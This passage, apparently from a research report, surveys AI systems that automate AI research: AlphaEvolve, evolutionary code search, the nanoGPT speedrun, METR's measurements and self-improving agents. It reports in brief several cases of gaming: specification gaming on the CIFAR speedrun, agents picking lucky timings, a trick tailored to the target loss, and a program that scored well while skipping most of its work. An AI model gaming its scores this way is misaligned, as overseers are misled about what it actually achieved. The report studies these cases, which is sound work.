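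AlphaEvolve first runs each new program on small, easy tests, and moves it to harder ones only if it does well, much as in the search for Lion. A search needs only thousands of candidates, so AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one. At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of its two models, supplied most of the ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones.

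AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method uses. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a training procedure that searches for such methods by gradient descent. Over 15 successive edits, it changed the optimiser, added noise to the gradients, and added terms to the loss that pull the answer towards integers and half-integers. The searches in earlier sections changed the same parts of a learning algorithm, but here the procedure solved a mathematical problem and did not train an AI model.

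### Fuller data centres and a faster kernel

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of processors while it still has free memory can take no more jobs, and the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job. If the job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processors and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is:

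−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms penalise imbalance. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 5 processors and 64 gigabytes free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.25 and scores −4.6. The scheduler picks the first machine, which will have 4 processors and 16 gigabytes left. The second would have had one processor and 48 gigabytes left, a combination few jobs could use.

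Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads not used in the search, then deployed it across Google. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. The formula had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

A second search improved a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chip, which multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size, using half of the shapes collected from real users. The researchers kept the other half for testing. With its rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the one experts had written, and Gemini's total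 training time fell by 1 per cent.

The significance of two other results depends on the baseline. AlphaEvolve made FlashAttention, a central routine in language models, 32 per cent faster in one configuration used to serve a model. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but the standard design software independently made the same saving at a later design stage.

Peran and colleagues note that nobody outside Google can replicate the production results and propose that researchers label such claims as coming from closed systems.

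### What a faster part does for the whole

Google's two figures imply how much of the training time the kernel used. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3 per cent, of its former time, which saves 18.7 per cent. To save 1 per cent of the whole run, it must have taken 1/18.7 of the total, or about 5.3 per cent. (If Google means that the kernel takes 23 per cent less time, the share is 4.3 per cent.)

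In general, speeding up a part that takes a share f of the time by a factor s saves f(1 − 1/s) of the total. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. For this kernel it gives:

| Kernel speedup | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Instantaneous | 5.3% |

Each success also leaves less to gain. After the first improvement, a second one of 23 per cent would save only 0.8 per cent.

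This limit does not apply to a better learning algorithm, which shortens the whole run. An optimiser that reduces the number of steps by a factor of 1.1, about the gain Wen and colleagues measured for Muon on their largest models, shortens the run by 9 per cent. A modest improvement in learning can therefore save as much as several impressive kernel improvements. Yet the gains Google reported in its own AI systems in 2025 all came from running existing computations more efficiently. Such gains are easy to confirm with a short test, which fits the pattern Cunningham and colleagues expected.

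If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, a 1 per cent saving equals about four days of progress. Even if AlphaEvolve had made every part of training 23 per cent faster, the gain would equal less than three months of progress.

The saving in labour may matter more. Tuning the kernel took days. It usually takes "several months", according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks, according to the announcement. But Amdahl's law applies to research too, so if tuning kernels takes up 5 per cent of a team's time, automating it completely frees only that 5 per cent.

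Repeating such searches also brings less each time. In Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, the possible improvements are apples on a tree, and an agent can reach only the share λ that hangs low enough. If an agent works alone, with effort x and picking rate r, the share left on the tree is:

λe^(−rx) + (1 − λ)

Suppose an agent can find 30 per cent of the possible improvements to a system, and each round of work finds nine-tenths of those it can still find. The first round finds 27 per cent of all possible improvements, and a second round of equal effort finds only 2.7 per cent. A stronger model can find improvements that the first could not, which produces another large gain. The process sustains itself only if each generation of agents, without human help, improves its successor by more than its predecessor improved it. A single 1 per cent saving cannot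 show whether that holds. Testing it would take figures for several generations of Gemini working on the same systems.

### Use since the announcement

Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, and that one of its circuit designs went into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data written by Spanner, Google's main database, by 20 per cent. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's total training time.

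Some outside customers reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made a type of chemistry model about four times as fast to train and run. Google chose these examples for publicity and did not describe the starting code. Experts had already worked on Gemini's training code for years, so there was probably less left to improve. AlphaEvolve has been on sale to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

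### TTT-Discover: training the model during the search

During a search, AlphaEvolve's language model gets better examples as the database improves, but its weights stay the same. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which uses reinforcement learning to update a language model's weights from its own attempts at the problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises log E[exp(βR)], where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose a cautious strategy always scores 1, while a bold one scores 3 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. Their average rewards are 1 and 0.3, so ordinary training favours the cautious strategy. With β = 2, the new objective is 2.0 for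 the cautious strategy and 3.7 for the bold one.

The system also reuses earlier solutions as starting points. It judges each by the best result that came from it, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A run has 50 training steps with 512 attempts each and costs about $500 with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model:

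| | Best human result | Best of 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 chip (microseconds) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Erdős minimum-overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |

TriMul is a routine from AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. The organisers of the kernel competition judged that the winning code took a similar approach to the best human entries but executed it better. They warned that its use of low-precision numbers could make full workloads unstable. On a second kernel task, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry.

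Independent attempts did badly on the kernels but well on the Erdős problem, where they beat AlphaEvolve's published bound of 0.380924. These attempts involved neither training the model nor reusing solutions, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. The training prepares the model for only one problem, so it is not meant to make the model better at proposing solutions in the next search.

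### EvoX: evolving the search strategy

People wrote the rules by which AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model rewrite those rules during the search. A strategy in EvoX determines which program to edit, which others to show the model, and whether to ask for a small refinement or a new design. If the best score barely improves over a tenth of the budget, the model writes a new strategy, using a record of how earlier ones performed and statistics on the current programs.

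On a task of filtering a noisy signal, EvoX began by picking programs at random and then tried refining only the best one, without much success. It made its largest gain after it began combining programs with different strengths, such as a smooth output and a short delay. Its final score was 34 per cent higher than that of a search that picked programs at random throughout.

Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks, with 100 candidates per run, and it beat three other open systems on most of them. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5 out of 100, against 56.2 for the next best system. But some of the headline results depend on one lucky run. In a task about placing models on GPUs, the best of EvoX's three runs scored 30.5, against 26.3 for the best rival. Its three runs averaged 27.7, so the other two must have averaged about 26.3, no better than the rival.

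*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) ran EvoX and two other evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks. On a task about sending data between clouds, EvoX ranked last by the expected result of a single run but first by the best result of 40 runs. Most papers report one to three runs, so their rankings may be weak evidence of which system is better.

### Whether evolution beats simpler searches

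Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. The results were clearly worse on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Few others have made such checks. According to *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), Yang and Shi audited 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking and found that none had been compared with a random search given an equal budget.

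*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. On nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each method, the first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost. The second method also beat a specialised agent in six of ten machine-learning competitions, while the first beat that agent in only two. Showing the model earlier programs therefore seems to help with machine-learning code, even without selecting the best ones.

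A fair budget is hard to define. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each candidate costs more than an independent one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that it costs about six times as many tokens. They compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling, first with equal numbers of candidates and then with equal tokens. A ratio of 1.05 means that evolution scored 5 per cent higher:

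| Task | Equal candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (spreading out points) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between clouds | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Placing models on GPUs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting tokens lowered evolution's average lead only from 9 to 7 per cent. Checking the winning programs made a much larger difference. One system had seemed to schedule transactions five times as well as sampling, but its best program had scheduled 3 of the 300 and skipped the rest. Without such programs, its lead was 2 per cent.

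A lead of a few per cent can still be valuable. AlphaEvolve's record for packing circles improved on the previous one by only 0.07 per cent. Oved and colleagues also acknowledge that evolution was still improving when their comparison stopped, while sampling had levelled off, so larger budgets would probably favour evolution. The same pattern appears in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, where evolution kept improving over 64 candidates and prompting alone gained little after the first few. That study gave both methods the same number of candidates but did not match the number of tokens they used.

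Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reply that the baselines of Gideoni and colleagues did not consistently beat AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. Their method generates many edits to the best program so far, keeps any that is at least as good, and repeats. It has no database or rules for diversity. On circle packing, it beat independent sampling and set a record by a margin in the eighth decimal place, in under five hours on eight chips. It also beat AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős problem but fell well short of AlphaEvolve on a third problem. The method is still evolution in its simplest form, so these results are evidence against the need for elaborate machinery more than against building on earlier programs.

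If the evolutionary search adds little, the results depend mostly on the language model and on how people set up the problem. Gideoni and colleagues took a problem on which AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and rewrote it to cover a larger class of functions. Every method they tried then reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Hints in the prompt also matter. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs with an expert's prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

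Google DeepMind reported that most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, reported that they spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules as early results exposed constraints they had left out. A better Gemini automatically improves AlphaEvolve's edits, but for the feedback to run without people, AI would also have to decide what to search for and how to score it.

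## The nanoGPT speedrun and autoresearch: agents against a public record

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The hardware and the target stay fixed, and anyone can read the code behind every record, so outsiders can compare the contributions of people and AI agents, which they cannot do for Google's internal results with AlphaEvolve. In the first 77 records, up to March 2026, AI systems received credit for about 1 per cent of the total speedup. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the public record does not yet show them speeding up the competition as a whole.

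### How the speedrun works

Contestants train a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a machine with eight H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. A model with that loss is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among e^3.28 ≈ 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants may change the network, the optimiser, the training settings and the low-level code. The official list of records, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, begins with a 45-minute run from May 2024.

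Each new record starts from the code of the one before. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 86.1 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of known techniques added a further factor of 3.0, and inventions added a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, while a third of the later ones did.

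Most of the later gains were small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) lists the changes that brought the record down to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The largest saved about 4 seconds each. One varied how much of the preceding text the model could use as training went on, and another used different batch sizes for different parts of the network. By the post's rough estimates, about two-thirds of the savings came from changes to the model and its training, and a third from engineering.

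### Muon

The one new idea among the first 20 records was Muon, the matrix-based optimiser that Wen and colleagues later compared with AdamW and Lion. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does their momentum, the running average of recent gradients. Any such matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of M in each. In an ordinary momentum step, a few strong directions account for most of the change. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but gives them all a strength of about 1. Lion does something similar to single weights when it keeps only the sign of each update.

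Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a method called Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication and addition. In its simplest form, the computer scales M so that no strength exceeds 1 and then repeats the step

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each step turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the directions unchanged. A strength of 1 stays at 1, while a strength of 0.2 rises to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995 over six steps. Muon's formula has an extra term that brings small strengths close to 1 in fewer steps.

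In October 2024, Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes (21 per cent). Cunningham and Shetty list three large models whose developers have since used it: Kimi K2 (a trillion weights), Arcee Trinity (400 billion) and GLM-4.5 (355 billion). Muon is now part of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. In Wen and colleagues' tests, its advantage shrank as models got larger, so these large models probably gained less than the speedrun did.

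### How much of the progress came from AI

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. All four systems were built specially for research and optimisation.

| System | Main changes | Record before and after (seconds) | Cut | ln(before/after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Faster communication between chips; better gates on skip connections | 159.4 → 157.5 | 1.2% | 0.012 |
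| Locus | Two chip operations merged into one | 106.9 → 105.9 | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| Aster | Better memory access in a kernel | 92.1 → 91.68 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Station | Higher minimum learning rate; short texts first | 90.96 → 89.76 | 1.3% | 0.013 |

The times come from the list of records in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). Each speedup is measured as ln(old time/new time), because logarithms can be added across records and percentage cuts cannot. The four AI records total 0.039, which is 1.1 per cent of the ln(2,700/86.1) = 3.45 for the whole history, from 45 minutes (2,700 seconds) to 86.1 seconds. Muon alone cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, which comes to 0.23, about six times as much as the four AI records together.

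This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because people had already made the easy gains before the first AI record, number 32. From that record to number 77, total progress was ln(159.4/86.1) = 0.62, and AI systems contributed 6.4 per cent of it. They set 4 of those 46 records, or 9 per cent, and their records cut training time by an average of 1.0 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for the others.

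METR rated all four AI contributions as shallow or moderate in depth, but noted that they looked much like a random sample of recent human contributions. Station also found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

The share could be too high, because the teams did not disclose how much computing power their agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work. It could also be too low, because contestants may have used AI without crediting it.

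A further AI contribution came in June 2026. According to Wang (2026), a system from Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or by 3 per cent. That is worth 0.030, almost as much as the other four combined, and it raises the AI share of all progress to about 2 per cent. (Brunborg's list has no record at exactly 77.34 seconds, so the official gain may differ slightly.)

#### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

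AI has made a larger contribution to a sister competition, in which contestants race to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 using a single A100 chip. Hiverge's system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, a larger percentage than Muon cut from the nanoGPT speedrun record. People had put less work into this competition, so there were probably more improvements left to find.

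*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same task. Fable's best time was 1.828 seconds, but the organisers have not acknowledged it as a record. As the post's title suggests, some of the gain may have come from specification gaming, satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

### Autoresearch

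In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a simple setup in which a general-purpose coding agent improves the training code of a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains a model for about five minutes on one H100, and keeps the change if the loss on held-out text is lower. It then starts again from the improved code.

The starting code was already good. It came from nanochat, Karpathy's project for training a small chatbot cheaply. In a January post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that nanochat could outperform GPT-2 after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 had taken a week and cost about $43,000. Many of nanochat's recent improvements had come from the speedrun.

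Over about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20. Together they cut the time nanochat takes to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent, so the average successful change saved a little over half a per cent. At the historical rate of progress, 2.5-fold a year, an 11 per cent saving equals about six weeks.

The agent adjusted AdamW's constants, for example, and added a multiplier to the step that normalises the network's attention calculations. Karpathy said that "all the adjustments are 'real'" and that he had not found them by hand, but that the work was not yet novel research. The agent also changed the random seed, which looks like an example of the winner's curse. The 11 per cent gain is more reliable than the scores from the five-minute tests that guided the search, because it comes from a much longer training run.

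Autoresearch shows that an ordinary agent can improve code that an expert has already tuned, but not that the agent could keep doing so at the same rate. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, a second run by the same agent would improve the code much less.

### What agents achieved with larger budgets

In 2025, agents using models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble even repeating what people had done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested them on 19 tasks, each of which started from the code of one nanoGPT record and required the agent to reproduce the next. Some versions of the tasks included hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like a research paper.

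By May 2026, agents could briefly take the lead in a version of the speedrun that focuses on optimisers and counts training steps instead of seconds. The AI company Prime Intellect had its agents do about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggled to think of new methods, and they needed ideas from human records to keep improving. They also had trouble working without supervision. Opus repeatedly stopped, while OpenAI's Codex kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

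In July, METR tried to measure the value of such work by comparing its cost with that of human labour. It interviewed two people who had set 25 records between them and estimated that a 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR then gave agents five days and up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds.

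After METR retimed the results, Claude Opus 4.8's final code was about 1.5 per cent faster than the starting point and GPT-5.5's was about 1 per cent faster. The apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, because the agents had selected lucky timings. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human experts would make equal progress, and above which paying people would be cheaper. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

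These figures depend heavily on the estimate of what it costs people to find an improvement. At $1,000 for a 1 per cent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR also thought its setup was inefficient, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most runs' costs. Cheaper experiments would lower the cost of each gain, but METR did not expect them to raise the maximum speedup much.

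The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted those accounting for roughly 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster code for feeding data to the chips, which the agent wrote after studying the timing of each training step. The maintainer would have rejected a trick that stopped training part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. The trick saves time in the competition but would be of little use elsewhere, because it is tailored to one target loss. The maintainer described much of the rest as "fiddling with knobs".

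### METR's survey of discovery rates

Even if AI is credited with only a small share of the records, it could have a large effect on the overall pace, since people might work faster with its help. In August 2026, METR therefore looked for changes in the rate of discovery, regardless of who was credited, and used January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might have become visible. Agents collected and analysed all the data. METR checked their work but warned that some errors probably remained.

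The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The count for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 to 39 by early August. AI found at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. METR also linked 15 of the 36 in cURL to AI, but for 14 of them the only evidence was that the finder worked for an AI security company. But many of the flaws were minor, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

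Mathematics also seemed to have sped up, though METR found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers a month almost doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but a count of papers is weak evidence of their value. In 2026, AI helped solve two problems from established lists of open questions, and part of a third.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on optimisation:

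| Series | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Regular since September 2025 | Five contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Latest record about 23% faster | Latest record |
| Hutter Prize, for compressing Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi, commercial optimisation software | Gains of 0.6% to 13% per yearly release | None |
| MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems | Most active in 2019 and 2020 | None |
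| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year | One 0.6% speed improvement |
| Theoretical limit on matrix multiplication | Exponent down by 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

Some of these series could hardly have shown a change by August, because Gurobi's 2026 release had not come out and the Hutter Prize record and the matrix-multiplication exponent improve only every few years. The speedruns and Stockfish are better evidence because contributors improve them often. METR called the result puzzling, since systems such as TTT-Discover had recently beaten the best known solutions to several optimisation problems at little cost.

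### Why optimisation might lag behind

METR suggested several explanations, including differences in spending. Companies have an urgent reason to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work. Nobody has spent anything like that on chess programs or speedruns. But METR's July tests suggest that more money would not have helped the models of the time much, since they made only small gains even with budgets of $10,000.

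Language models may also be better at finding vulnerabilities than at finding optimisations, either because of their training or because of the nature of the problems. The available data may be better in some fields than in others. Progress is also measured differently, since a minor vulnerability adds as much to a count as a serious one, while a small optimisation improves a speed record only slightly.

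Secrecy is the explanation that matters most for takeoff. AI companies have good reason to hide better training methods from competitors, so discoveries could be accelerating inside laboratories without changing the public record. There is some evidence of such secrecy. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has also limited how much its public models will help develop frontier language models, so outsiders may not be able to use the models' full abilities for this work.

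OpenAI's own results also suggest faster progress than the public series do. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. A measure of how badly the models predict OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. More computing power and better data also lower this measure, so it cannot show how much of the change came from better algorithms, let alone from algorithms that AI discovered.

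### Stronger agents and a 6.7-second record

Agents have become much better at the speedrun than the ones METR tested in July. In August, Prime Intellect published results from 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on the optimiser version. The baseline was 3,290 steps, and people had by then lowered their record to 2,600. These are some of the best results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

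| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap to human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 41 per cent of the gap on the first day and as much again over the following week, so it did not run out of improvements as quickly as the apple-picking model might suggest. The harness (the code and tools around the model) also affected the results. Kimi K3 closed only 46 per cent of the gap with a different harness. Prime Intellect found that the stronger models chose better experiments, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and all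 the successful ingredients resembled published ones.

METR now uses a restricted version of the competition, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test new models before release. In September, it was one of five tasks METR (2026) used to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. A stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so well on the speedrun that METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. That judgement also relied on information from Anthropic, and METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

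The main speedrun record has meanwhile fallen much faster than before. Brunborg lists a drop from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds, which combined many changes to the optimiser, the network and the low-level code. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the time further, to 6.7 seconds, a reduction of 83 per cent and more than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined.

Brunborg noticed that the machine's CPUs were mostly idle during training. The CPUs now use 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps most with text that recurs on the web, such as stock phrases and famous quotations. On a few well-known passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, the record-setting model's loss was below 0.2, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.

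The nanoGPT series therefore no longer fits METR's August finding. On the logarithmic scale, progress from 45 minutes to 67.56 seconds was 3.7, and the two latest records added 2.3. But there is no evidence so far that agents caused the change. If neither record came from an agent, AI's share of all progress has fallen back to about 1.2 per cent.

The new record may also be weak evidence of progress at the frontier. A speedrun model trains for only a few seconds on very little text, so a large lookup table gives it much information it would otherwise lack. A frontier model learns most common phrases from its far larger training set, so the same table would probably help it much less.

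## The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE²: agents that rewrite agents

The agents in the nanoGPT speedrun edited the code that trains a small model. Agents can also edit the code of other agents, or their own. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on a coding benchmark from 20 to 50 per cent by editing its own code. In July 2026, the company Weco announced AIDE², which took eight days to produce a research agent that did at least as well as one Weco's engineers had tuned for two years. There is less evidence on whether an improved agent is also better at producing the next improvement, which is the question that matters most for takeoff.

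### Changing the harness or the weights

Most self-improving agents change only their harness (the code, tools and prompts around the language model), because changing the model's weights takes further training. The harness is ordinary text, so a language model can rewrite part of it in minutes, and the system can test the result without training anything.

A few systems change both their harness and their model. One agent in *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment built for such experiments, first scored 82 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It rewrote its harness and reached 85 per cent. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train a new version of its model, which scored 88 per cent.

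### From proof to testing

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* a program that could rewrite any part of itself. His later article *2006* (2007) summarizes the design. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that defines its goal. A proof searcher goes through possible pairs of a proof and a new program until it finds a proof that switching to the new program would increase utility, and the machine then switches.

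The proof must also show that switching now is better than searching further for other rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore called each rewrite globally optimal, meaning that the machine cannot make a small improvement that blocks a larger one. The same guarantee covers rewrites of the proof searcher.

In practice, such proofs are almost never available. A code-search tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the model's training and the task, and nobody knows how to prove which in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with an experiment. The system makes the change, runs the new agent on a benchmark and checks its score. This gives up the guarantee that a change is an improvement, since a change can score well by luck or damage something the benchmark does not measure.

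### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. A routine that the researchers wrote examines the parent's failures on the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
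3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 or more.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Each run produced 80 new agents. The starting agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages of text. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The model weights stayed frozen throughout.

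Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
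| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, parent is always the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive did the most damage, because one bad edit then made all the later ones harder. Weak agents were also useful as ancestors. Two of the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement did not require a better editor. The 11-point difference suggests that better editors helped, as does the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51 per cent in the full system and 33 per cent with the fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run three times with similar results, but a SWE-bench run took two weeks and they reported only one for each version.

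The Polyglot scores in the table are too high, as we would expect when a search selects the best agent using its scores on 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of the tasks, up from 14.2 per cent for the starting agent.

The new harnesses varied a lot in how well they worked with other models. The SWE-bench harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The Polyglot harness, which the system had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude's score on that benchmark only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

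### AIDE²: eight days against two years

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents that fix software. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which evolves agents that do machine-learning research. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version. The system keeps the rewrite only if it earns a higher grade.

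The outer agent was the version Weco's engineers had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agent started as a simplified version of Weco's earlier software and ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent stayed the same for the whole run, so no agent edited itself. The loop was recursive only in that each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next.

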